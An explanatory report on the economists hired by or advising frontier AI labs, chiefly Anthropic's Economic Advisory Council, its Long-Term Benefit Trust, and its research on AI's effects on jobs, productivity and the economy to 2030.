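# Economic advisory councils and chief economists at frontier AI labs

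## What posts do economists hold at AI labs, and what power does each carry?

Since late 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been hiring economists and seeking advice from outside ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appointed a chief economist in October 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, formed an Economic Advisory Council of outside economists in April 2025 and later added professors to its staff. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, announced a director of "AGI economics" in May 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

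Economists at frontier AI labs study how AI affects jobs, wages and growth, a subject in which their companies have a large financial stake. Most can only research and advise, but one, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, helps choose most of Anthropic's board.

### Why an AI company wants economists

Part of the power of these posts comes from access to data. Every request typed into Claude or ChatGPT records some of the work a person wanted done, and only the company running the model has the full set. In its job advert for a *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*, Anthropic promises recruits "usage patterns across millions of real-world AI interactions" to use in their forecasts. It publishes summaries of these patterns as the Anthropic Economic Index. An economist at a university or a finance ministry can run surveys and study payroll figures, but neither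 shows what a worker asked the model to do.

Governments also want to know how AI affects the economy, but the evidence so far is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They found that AI's effects on the labour market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed", and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, picked the Stanford economist Chad Jones to co-lead a task force on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Jones also joined Anthropic in 2026.

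The companies also need support for their policy positions from people officials will listen to. When OpenAI (2024) announced its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, it gave him a research agenda on growth, job creation and the economic effects of building AI infrastructure. It hoped the work would help policymakers "maximize the benefits of AI as an economic driver" and expected it to help OpenAI serve its developers and business customers. That is a lot to ask of one research programme, and the announcement assumed that the benefits would be large. Anthropic has gone further into policy. Its Economic Futures Program invited outside authors to present proposals at symposia in Washington and London in 2025.

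Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed a July 2026 call for new policies and institutions, as did 15 Nobel laureates (Reuters, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact*, 2026).

### The vocabulary, with a bookkeeper as the example

Four terms appear in nearly everything these economists write. A bookkeeper at a small plumbing firm, for example, might spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week entering invoices and receipts, 8 checking the accounts against the bank statement, 6 on payroll, and 10 on the phone with late payers and the owner.

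**Exposure** is the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks of a job. If a worker spends 24 of her 40 hours on invoices and the bank check, and AI can do or speed up only those tasks, her job is 60% exposed. That doesn't mean the job will disappear. The firm might keep her on to chase the late payers she never had time for.

**Augmentation** means using AI to help a person do a task. The bookkeeper asks the model why the accounts are $200 out, looks at its suggestions and decides which entry to correct. **Automation** means handing over the whole task. The invoices go straight to the model, which enters them without her. Her exposure is 60% either way, so an economist cannot tell from the score which is happening. To find out, the economist needs the labs' private data on how people use the model.

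**Labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. It can also be calculated for a single firm. Suppose the plumbing firm has $500,000 a year left after paying for materials and spends $300,000 of that on wages. Labour's share is 60%. If the owner replaces the bookkeeper, who earned $50,000, with a $5,000 AI subscription, wages fall to $250,000, or 50%. The other half goes to the owner and the AI company, which passes a little of its part on to its own staff. The national labour share may hardly change if the bookkeeper finds another job at similar pay, but it falls if thousands of bookkeepers cannot.

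### Adviser, chief economist, academic on leave, trustee

Outside advisers have the loosest tie to the company. The company picks them, but they keep their university jobs and salaries and remain free to publish independent research. The Kleinman Center's *Ioana Marinescu* describes one such adviser, a labour economist who sits on Anthropic's council alongside an academic career. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications* reported that Anthropic announced the council on 28 April 2025 and wanted its input on where to expand research for the Economic Index. In Hendrick's (2025) *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, one of the ten original members, described the work as guiding research and giving feedback on Anthropic's assessments of its economic impact. Advisers can therefore influence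 which questions the company asks, but the company decides what data to show them and whether to act on their advice.

A chief economist is an employee whom the company can dismiss, but who gets far closer to its data than any outsider. Pay is high even below the top post. Anthropic's February advert *Research Economist, Economic Research* (2026) offered $275,000 to $370,000 a year. OpenAI's announcement put its chief economist, Chatterji, in charge of research but gave him no say over products or the release of models. He was still in the post in August 2026, when the German report *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026) described him recruiting for his team.

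Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that the company did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasted this with chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings of a white-collar "bloodbath". This is at least one encouraging case in which an employee had some room to publish something the boss might dislike. It is not a very hard test, because an AI company can easily publish a finding that its product has not destroyed jobs, and a finding that put customers off would test that freedom better.

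An academic on leave draws a company salary and works with company data, but has a university post to return to and a scholarly reputation to protect. That ought to make it easier to object or quit. The employer still controls confidential data, though, and nobody at the company has to follow a visiting professor's advice. Korinek and Jones joined Anthropic, and the economist Alex Imas joined Google. In Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a July 2026 Washington Post article, Molly Kinder, who researches AI and work, was confident that these recruits would push for the release of more data. She also thought the public would lose something if the recruits could no longer speak freely, because there "isn't an endless bench of experts" whom people trust on this subject.

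Economists can also move between these categories. Korinek began as an outside adviser and later joined the staff he had been advising. Chatterji held a chair at Duke University when OpenAI appointed him.

A trustee's post is different because it carries a vote with legal force. Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees and elect most of the company's directors. The closest parallel at OpenAI was Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, who as a director could vote on the company's decisions. He was on the board when OpenAI hired Chatterji, and he praised the appointment in the announcement.

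| Date | Who | Company | Post | Kind of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Ronnie Chatterji | OpenAI | First chief economist | In-house chief economist |
| 28 April 2025 | Economic Advisory Council (ten members at the start) | Anthropic | Advice on economic research | Outside advisers |
| In post by July 2026 | Peter McCrory | Anthropic | Head of economics | In-house chief economist |
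| 2026, by July | Anton Korinek | Anthropic | Economist on the staff | Academic on leave |
| 2026, by July | Chad Jones | Anthropic | Economist on the staff | Academic on leave |
| 8 May 2026 (announced) | Alex Imas | Google DeepMind | Director of AGI Economics | In-house head of research |
| 9 July 2026 (announced) | Ben Bernanke | Anthropic | Member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustee |

Google DeepMind took some months to fill its post. Business Today (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company was advertising in London for a "Chief AGI Economist" to study "post-AGI economics, the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources". Google DeepMind's advert for a Director of AGI Economics has almost the same wording. The date for Imas comes from Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) and is the date of the announcement, which may not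 be the day he started.

### Ben Bernanke and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

On 9 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Bernanke had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He ran the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the 2008 financial crisis, and shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics for research on banks and financial crises. He is the only economist in the table with formal power over the company he advises.

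Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to fix a gap in company law. Stockholders normally elect directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have good reason to put stockholders' money first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But the public can't vote for directors, so it can't hold them to that purpose. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes a special class of stock, Class T, that carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic gave all of this stock to a trust of five people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust's share of the board would grow in stages and reach a majority within four years.

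Anthropic confirmed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its public share sale, that the Trust's directors make up a majority of the authorised board, with four of seven seats. The company's seven co-founders control the vote for the other three through a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, according to the filing, as quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Even Amazon's shares, about 14.6% of the stock, carry no vote on general matters, according to Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*. Bernanke owns no stock but has more formal say over the board than Amazon does.

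The Trust's board majority was less secure in practice than on paper. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter in early October and found only three of the Trust's four seats filled. One director had resigned in May, and the trustees had not yet replaced him. The board was therefore split evenly between three directors from the Trust and three others, and under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

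Accounts also differ on whether the Trust can block a decision outright. Anthropic's 2023 description mentions a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. loops found the same right in the charter, where it covers actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and guessed that it was meant to let the trustees respond through their directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions, under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. Both accounts may describe the same power, since a board majority can block most things. Outsiders could not settle the question without the trust agreement, which was not public when loops and the Journal wrote.

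The same gap makes it hard to judge how secure the trustees are. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported a paper's conclusion that investors can terminate the body meant to restrain them. The founders' 50.1% might now protect the Trust from such a vote or let the founders decide it, depending on whose votes the agreement counts.

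Trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and receive pay "only for their time and service". Anthropic did not give a figure in its announcement. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the Trust can renew without limit, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) compares this process to succession on a hospital board.

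These rules remove the most direct reason to favour the company, but a trustee could still hope for a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and, as Anthropic announced, stepped down to join the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that he moved in August to become chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, but the trust's value depends on its independence, so it would be better to have a waiting period between the two jobs.

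Bernanke has much less power over Anthropic's economic research than over the choice of its board. Anthropic said only that he "will lend his insight to our economic research", along with other areas of its work. The announcement gave him no power to commission a study, see the usage data or insist on publication. His role in economics is much like that of an advisory council member, except that McCrory's team knows he helps elect the board above them. His seat is not reserved for an economist. In its October filing, Anthropic listed the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, so his successor could come from any of them.

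## Who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and what has it done?

Anthropic announced its Economic Advisory Council on 28 April 2025 and asked the members to advise on AI's effects on jobs, growth and society. Four of the eight original members later contributed to a company paper on economic policy, and two have made small contributions to Anthropic's research. The council appears to have published nothing as a group, so outsiders can judge it only by what individual members have done.

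### The members and their terms

Shapiro's *Anthropic Forms Economic Advisory Council to Guide AI Impact Research* and Verdict name the same eight founding members. Most of the posts below come from Shapiro's article, which was written with help from ChatGPT.

| Member | Post when the council began | Field and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | Professor, George Mason University; chairman of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre | Generalist; co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution |
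| Oeindrila Dube | Professor, University of Chicago | Conflict and poverty |
| John Horton | Associate professor, MIT Sloan School of Management | Labour markets, market design and AI |
| Anton Korinek | Professor, University of Virginia | Economics of AI |
| John List | Professor, University of Chicago | Field experiments |
| Ioana Marinescu | Associate professor, University of Pennsylvania | Labour markets and competition law |
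| Tomas Philipson | Former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers | Health economics; invests in healthcare companies |
| Silvana Tenreyro | Professor, London School of Economics | Macroeconomics; former member of the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates |

Only Horton, Korinek and Marinescu work directly on AI and jobs. The others bring experience in related fields or in government. Philipson served in the White House under Donald Trump from 2017 to 2020. Marinescu worked at the Justice Department under Joe Biden from 2022 to 2024, and the Kleinman Center credits her with helping to add effects on workers to the government's merger guidelines. Anthropic could fairly claim that it hears from economists both parties had trusted.

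Eight is a safer figure for the founding group than the ten that Hendrick gave in June 2025. Anthropic had said it would expand the council, so two people could have joined in the six weeks before Hendrick's article. But the article named no new members, and every university it mentioned matches one of the original eight. Anthropic may have added people since, but no later addition or departure is public.

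It is unclear whether Korinek is still on the council. Waters (2026), in *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, reported in March that Korinek was joining the economics team of the Anthropic Institute, on leave from the University of Virginia. His undated Brookings biography, *Anton Korinek*, still lists him as a council member, but it may predate his new job. He ought to have given up the seat, since an employee cannot give the company outside advice.

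Korinek took no pay for the council role, which Hendrick says was to keep his independence as a researcher. Whether the other seven members are paid is not public. An unpaid adviser might still hope for a job at the company, so forgoing pay is a weaker guarantee of independence than it sounds. News that Anthropic was hiring Korinek came less than eleven months after the council's launch, though that does not show that he went easy on the company as an adviser.

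### Comments on Anthropic's research

Korinek told Hendrick that he gave feedback on Anthropic's assessments to make sure they "capture the full picture". Most of this feedback is given in private, and there is little public record of it.

One trace of the council's involvement is in the September 2025 edition of the Economic Index, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). Appel and colleagues thank about fifty people at the front, none of them founding members of the council, but in a footnote they thank one founding member, Korinek, for an observation about how technologies spread. In the past, firms needed skilled workers to figure out what a new machine was good for, which took years. AI may be able to do some of this itself, so it could spread faster than electricity or the personal computer did. The point is important because faster adoption would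 leave workers less time to adapt. But Anthropic's staff provided the data and the analysis.

A year later, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) thanked Philipson for comments on an earlier version of their model of the economy to 2030. Korinek, the lead author, was by then an employee, so the paper is not the council's work. Philipson is the only founding member of the council among the 22 people thanked. The list also includes Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on output is slightly below even the paper's "modest" scenario. Anthropic evidently doesn't need a council to get comments from eminent economists, including sceptical ones.

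### The policy paper of October 2025

The council's clearest contribution is to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a paper that sets out nine policy ideas. Anthropic grouped the ideas by how badly AI disrupts work and attributed most of them to council members, speakers at its symposia and independent researchers. It said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

Four of them suit almost any future, including one in which AI costs few jobs:

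- **Paying firms to train people.** Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass would give employers $10,000 a year for creating formal trainee posts. The money would come from existing subsidies for higher education.
- **Fairer tax treatment of training.** An American firm can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but faces limits on deducting the cost of training workers. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center would let it deduct all job-related training immediately.
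- **Closing corporate tax loopholes.** The tax specialist David Gamage would tax companies according to where their customers are, which makes it harder to move profits to a tax haven.
- **Faster permits for data centres and power lines.** State reviews can stretch the building of a new transmission line to ten years or more, and Anthropic wants governments to speed them up.

The council's only named contribution to these four is a sentence from Cowen: "I am all for permitting reform—the energy sector included."

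Two more ideas are meant for a world in which many workers lose jobs or take pay cuts. One is to copy Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Marinescu supports such "AI insurance". Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning supplied the details, including a budget that would start at roughly $700 million a year and rise or fall with the number of jobs lost to AI.

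The other is a set of taxes on AI, which Korinek developed with Lee Lockwood, a colleague at Virginia. If a law firm pays an AI company to draft contracts that junior lawyers used to write, the government loses the income tax those lawyers paid. It could recover some of that by taxing tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, whenever an AI company sells them. This works as long as people do most of the economy's consuming. If AI systems came to consume much of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood think it might be better to tax computing power and other hardware. A hardware tax would discourage some useful investment, but it might be the only way left for the public to get a share of the gains.

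The last three ideas are meant for a scenario with dramatic job losses and a sharp rise in inequality. Governments could set up sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) to buy stakes in AI and share the returns with citizens. Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy have proposed a British version, the "AI Bond". Gamage suggests a low annual tax on businesses' wealth alongside the tax on their income, because a company that hides one will find it harder to hide the other.

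The remaining proposal is a value-added tax, or VAT, which almost every rich country except the United States already has. It taxes spending, so it would keep raising money if wages became a smaller part of the economy. Horton supports it as "non-distortionary and to an extent, self-enforcing". It is partly self-enforcing because a business needs an invoice from the seller to reclaim the tax on its purchases, and that invoice makes the sale harder to hide. But "non-distortionary" is too strong, since a VAT raises prices and so reduces what an hour's work will buy.

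The paper names Cowen, Marinescu, Korinek and Horton, but not Dube, List, Philipson or Tenreyro, who may have contributed in conversation. Of the four named, only Korinek supplied a worked-out proposal.

Cowen's sentence supports something Anthropic already wanted and would benefit from, but adds no evidence or argument. If the council supplied nothing else, it would be fair to call it decorative. But Korinek's taxes would cut Anthropic's revenue and profit, yet the company wrote that they deserved serious study. That counts in the council's favour, though agreeing to study a tax costs the company much less than paying it would.

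In June, Anthropic (2026) published its own recommendations, the Economic Policy Framework, with tiers for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above any historical peak. In the lowest tier, Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. In the middle tier, it proposes longer unemployment benefits and says it would support rules to slow job losses if they applied to every firm. Taxes on tokens and computing power, which had been in the middle group in October, appear only in the highest tier, as possibilities that Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate".

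The October paper collected other people's ideas, while the June one sets out what the company itself supports, so the change isn't quite a retreat. Still, the proposal that would cost Anthropic the most money is now among those reserved for the most extreme case. Anthropic does not mention the council in the framework. It cites papers by Korinek and Marinescu, but it could have done so without the council.

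### Grants, symposia and the Chicago partnership

Anthropic has spent far more on outside research than on anything the council is known to have done. It launched the Economic Futures Program on 27 June 2025 to fund research and collect policy proposals (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000 each, plus $5,000 in Claude credit, and asked them to share findings within six months. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* reported that an in-house team, rather than the council, would award 20 to 50 of these grants. Fifty grants of $50,000 would have cost $2.5 million, a small sum for a company that investors had recently valued at $61.5 billion.

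For the symposia, authors sent in two- or three-page briefs on policies that a government could adopt within 18 months. Anthropic invited those with the best briefs to Georgetown University in Washington in September 2025 and to the London School of Economics in November, covering their travel and paying them a fee. The October paper drew directly on the Washington event, where Ball presented the trainee scheme. Tenreyro is a professor at the LSE, but nothing public connects her with the London event. Research institutions could also become partners and use Claude for free. By October Anthropic had promised another $10 million to expand the programme.

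The partnership with the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre, has closer links to the council's members. Shapiro lists Dube as co-director of the institute's work on socioeconomic inequality, and List teaches at the university. Anthropic agreed to give the institute's economists access to Claude, training in using AI for research, and online workshops on how it measures AI's economic effects. The economists would study productivity, how jobs change, and who gains or loses. The institute's executive director, Benjamin Krause, said the partnership would let them "engage directly with the data". It isn't clear whether he meant the data Anthropic already publishes, which anyone can use, or something more. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither Dube nor the council. Chicago has one of the world's best-known economics departments, so the company could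 easily have chosen it without an introduction from either professor.

### The $200 million research fund

Anthropic greatly increased its funding in June 2026, when it promised $200 million for the Economic Futures Research Fund. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the fund as an evolution of the original programme and pairs it with $150 million for a national fellowship scheme for people early in their careers. Details were scant at first, as *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) noted. The announcement came shortly after Anthropic said it was moving towards going public, when a company has good reason to want to look generous.

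The details followed on 22 July in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The fund has five priorities:

1. how firms bring AI into the workplace, and what that does to workers
2. retraining and job placement
3. income support for people who lose work to AI
4. ways to give workers a stake in AI-driven growth
5. public investment, including guaranteed jobs.

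Anthropic wants large randomised trials and ambitious pilots. One suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands its best job programmes to see whether they would still work in an emergency. Governments have been slow to fund this useful research, and they could learn much more from a trial on that scale than from a few dozen small papers.

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support roughly seven to 40 projects. Anthropic will not directly fund anything below $1 million, which is 20 times the old maximum, because it found many small grants hard to manage. It also won't accept applications from individuals. A doctoral student planning an inexpensive study of an awkward question about AI and jobs could have applied to the 2025 programme but cannot apply to this fund. The money will go to universities, research institutes and large nonprofits,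 some of which may hope for another grant.

Anthropic's announcements of the programme and the fund don't mention any role for the council. There's no public evidence that anyone consulted List about the fund, though it would be odd not to, since the fund is for large trials and he is best known for field experiments.

### Does the council improve the research or the company's image?

Private advice can be valuable. Academics routinely improve each other's papers with unpublished comments, and a good adviser may help a company most by talking it out of a bad study. Anthropic also needed outside help more in April 2025, before it hired Korinek and Jones. The footnote on how AI spreads and the proposals for taxing AI show that at least one member contributed useful ideas.

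The argument that the council mainly lends Anthropic its members' reputations rests partly on the company's introductory statement, quoted by Verdict, which cited their "extensive experience from the highest levels of government and world-leading research institutions". The members can only advise, and there are no public minutes, annual reports or dissents. Eight economists with such different backgrounds must sometimes disagree with Anthropic and with one another, but readers of Anthropic's research can't find out what they disagree about.

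Anthropic has made surprisingly little use of the council for publicity, though. In December 2026, its *Economic Research* page linked to the Economic Index, the Economic Futures Program and the Anthropic Institute, but not to the council. The most likely explanation is that the council mattered most in its first year, when it gave a small research team advice, contacts and some credibility. Anthropic now needs all three less because it has two prominent professors on staff and a Nobel laureate among its trustees.

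Some members have clearly been useful, but the council's existence gives outsiders little reason to put more trust in Anthropic's studies. Anthropic could easily change that by annually publishing what the members recommended, what the company did in response and what it paid them.

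## What have Anthropic's own economists found?

Anthropic's economists have found no clear effect of AI on American unemployment so far, though they see signs that companies are hiring fewer young people into the jobs where workers use AI most. They have also published three scenarios for 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. These range from one in which unemployment barely moves to one in which almost one in five knowledge workers is out of work.

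### The economists and their jobs

Peter McCrory leads the team. He was head of economics in April 2026, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic's head of economics answers our questions about AI* (2026), and chief economist by September, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Much of his own work compares how people use Claude today with official job figures.

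The Anthropic Institute's recruits look further ahead. Korinek studied financial crises before turning to AI, according to the Richmond Fed. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) calls him head of "transformative AI economic studies", the study of AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Jones is known for models of how new ideas drive growth, and Anthropic's scenarios use that approach to estimate how much AI could speed up research. Zoë Hitzig, who also joined the Institute, gave feedback on the scenarios.

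Korinek still speaks as a professor too. In *Transformative AI*, his June keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) said that the views were his own and came from research at the University of Virginia.

### How the Economic Index works

Anthropic first samples conversations, a million of them for the March 2026 edition. Claude, rather than Anthropic's staff, reads each anonymised transcript and answers set questions about it. The economists then work with the totals.

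Claude then matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in about 800 occupations. If the bookkeeper asks why her accounts are off by $200, the conversation goes under a bookkeeping task. The same question from a shop owner who does her own books goes under that task too, because the Index records the task and not the user's job.

Finally, Claude sorts conversations into augmentation and automation, though the difference can be small. Working through several drafts with Claude is augmentation, but asking it to edit an email and then make it more casual counts as automation.

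Appel and colleagues reported in January 2026 that augmentation made up 56% of conversations on Claude's website and app a year earlier, fell behind automation by August 2025 and recovered to 52% in November. PPC Land reported a share of 53% for February 2026. Automation is far more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude. In the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues classed 77% of these businesses' use as automation.

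Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition in June and added a record of what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

The June edition also linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their usage. One in ten thought they would probably lose their job within a year, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Users who delegated the most were the most hopeful about their pay and job security, perhaps because enthusiasts delegate more and worry less. The respondents were keen users and don't represent the workforce as a whole. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, against 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

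Usage data can't show whether AI is putting people out of work. If a law firm starts drafting its contracts with Claude, the Anthropic Economic Index records the same conversations whether the firm then sacks two lawyers, hires two more or takes on extra clients. It also excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini instead.

### Unemployment and hiring

To study jobs directly, McCrory and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff combined the Index with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, they scored each occupation for "observed exposure". This is roughly the share of working time spent on tasks people already use Claude for at work, with augmentation counting half as much as automation. Computer programmers scored 75% and data entry workers 67%. Thirty per cent of workers, including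 cooks and bartenders, had jobs that scored zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those who scored zero for exposure. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would catch a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in exposed jobs from 3% to 6%, but it could easily miss a difference of less than a point.

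Anthropic's economists found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in occupations exposed to AI averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The result is only just statistically significant, and some of those young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college. But the unemployment rate is a poor measure of this kind of harm, because a graduate who never gets a first job may give up looking and then not count as unemployed.

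Two later studies also found changes in hiring. In 66 interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced recruitment. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's own technical hiring. By August, its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic and its customers are hardly typical employers, but a weak statistical result seems more believable when interviews and a company's own hiring records agree with it.

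### The 1.8-point productivity estimate

The team's best-known figure comes from *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). McCrory and Alex Tamkin calculated that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity (output per hour of work), roughly doubling its recent growth rate.

Anthropic's economists had Claude look at 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and its estimates implied a time saving of about 80%. A worker who needs a fifth of the time can do five times as much of that task. Economists add up such gains using natural logarithms, and the natural logarithm of five is about 1.6.

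McCrory and Tamkin then weighted each task's gain by its share of the country's total pay, a method that rests on Hulten's theorem. For example, if tasks that account for 10% of all pay got the full gain, the weighted gain would be 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16, which means output per hour would rise by about 17%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.6 points a year. McCrory and Tamkin did the sum task by task, counted zero for any task they hadn't seen people use Claude for, and got 1.8 points a year.

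The result depends on the large assumptions that everyone in the economy adopts AI within ten years and that models never improve on those of November 2025. The second assumption makes the estimate too low. The 80% figure probably makes it too high, because it leaves out the time people spend checking and fixing Claude's work after the chat ends. Controlled trials, some with older models, had found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time.

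McCrory and Tamkin tested how well Claude estimates the time tasks take, using 1,000 real software tasks. The correlation between its estimates and the actual times was 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a respectable result, but it covers only software work. The correlation also measures only how well Claude tells long tasks from short ones, so its estimates of time saved could still be wrong.

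Anthropic's economists have since become more cautious, and the 1.8 figure should no longer be quoted as Anthropic's best estimate. In January, Appel and colleagues found that Claude fails more often as tasks get longer, and allowing for failed tasks cuts the estimate to about 1.0 point a year, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*. By September, Korinek and colleagues were starting their scenarios from a gain per task of 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter of the 2025 figure. At that level, AI makes a worker 35% to 57% more productive at a task, compared with about five times as productive under the 2025 figure. Their most extreme scenario reaches 0.80 by 2030, half of what the 2025 study estimated for models already in use.

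### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the team's most ambitious work, treats every job as a bundle of tasks. A companion web page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, uses a nurse as the example. AI might take over ordering the ward's supplies and help her draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. It might also give her new work, such as checking how well an AI system has prioritised incoming patients.

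Readers can change five inputs on the page:

- which tasks AI can do
- how much people use it for those tasks
- how much it does without a person
- how much more productive it makes the work
- how long a displaced worker takes to find a new job.

Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work that AI touches. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of the economy's tasks and people use it 60% of the time, so it touches 30% of all work. In the modest scenario, both figures are 20%, so it touches 4%. The share of this work that AI does alone ranges from half in the modest scenario to 90% in the extreme one. AI creates one new human task for every two it automates in the modest scenario, and none in the extreme.

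Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, about 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales or office jobs that AI can affect. The rest, such as electricians and cooks, do work that AI can't affect.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment, all workers, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
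| Unemployment, knowledge workers, % | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share, % | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

Other workers do well because their work becomes scarce. If AI makes building designs and permits quick to produce, developers want more buildings and have to compete for construction workers. Office workers can't retrain fast enough to meet the demand.

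Of every 100 workers, about 62 start in knowledge work. In the extreme case, those jobs shrink by 21.5%, so a little over 13 people lose theirs, which NPR rounds to nearly 14. Overall unemployment rises by about eight points, so roughly eight of the 13 are still out of work in 2030 and about five have found jobs elsewhere.

The fall in the labour share is just as large. Workers get $45 of every $100 the economy produces, down from $60, a quarter less. But the economy produces $132 for every $100 it would have produced without AI, and 45% of that is again about $60. Workers as a group therefore earn about what they would have earned anyway, while the owners of capital go from $40 to about $72. Knowledge workers' total pay is 31% lower, and nearly all of that lost pay goes to other workers.

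Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would cover knowledge workers' losses. That is roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, America's public pensions and health insurance for the elderly. The country could afford it, but the economists point out that compensation on this scale usually doesn't happen on its own.

Some of these results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. One is how quickly employers cut pay when they need fewer people. If pay adjusts at once, knowledge workers' unemployment in the extreme scenario is only 2.6%, but their pay is 42% lower than without AI. If it adjusts very slowly, pay holds up and unemployment reaches 24%. Another is how fast the economy can add computers and other capital. The economists assume it can do so fairly easily, which leaves average pay 9.7% higher than without AI. If it adds capital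 much more slowly, average pay is 9.2% lower. The web page's finding that average wages rise in all three scenarios is therefore much less secure than it looks.

Anthropic lists the objections of the outside economists who read an early draft but doesn't say who made each one. Several reviewers pointed out that AI may raise the returns to capital and that pay in exposed jobs may diverge from pay elsewhere, and the team added both effects.

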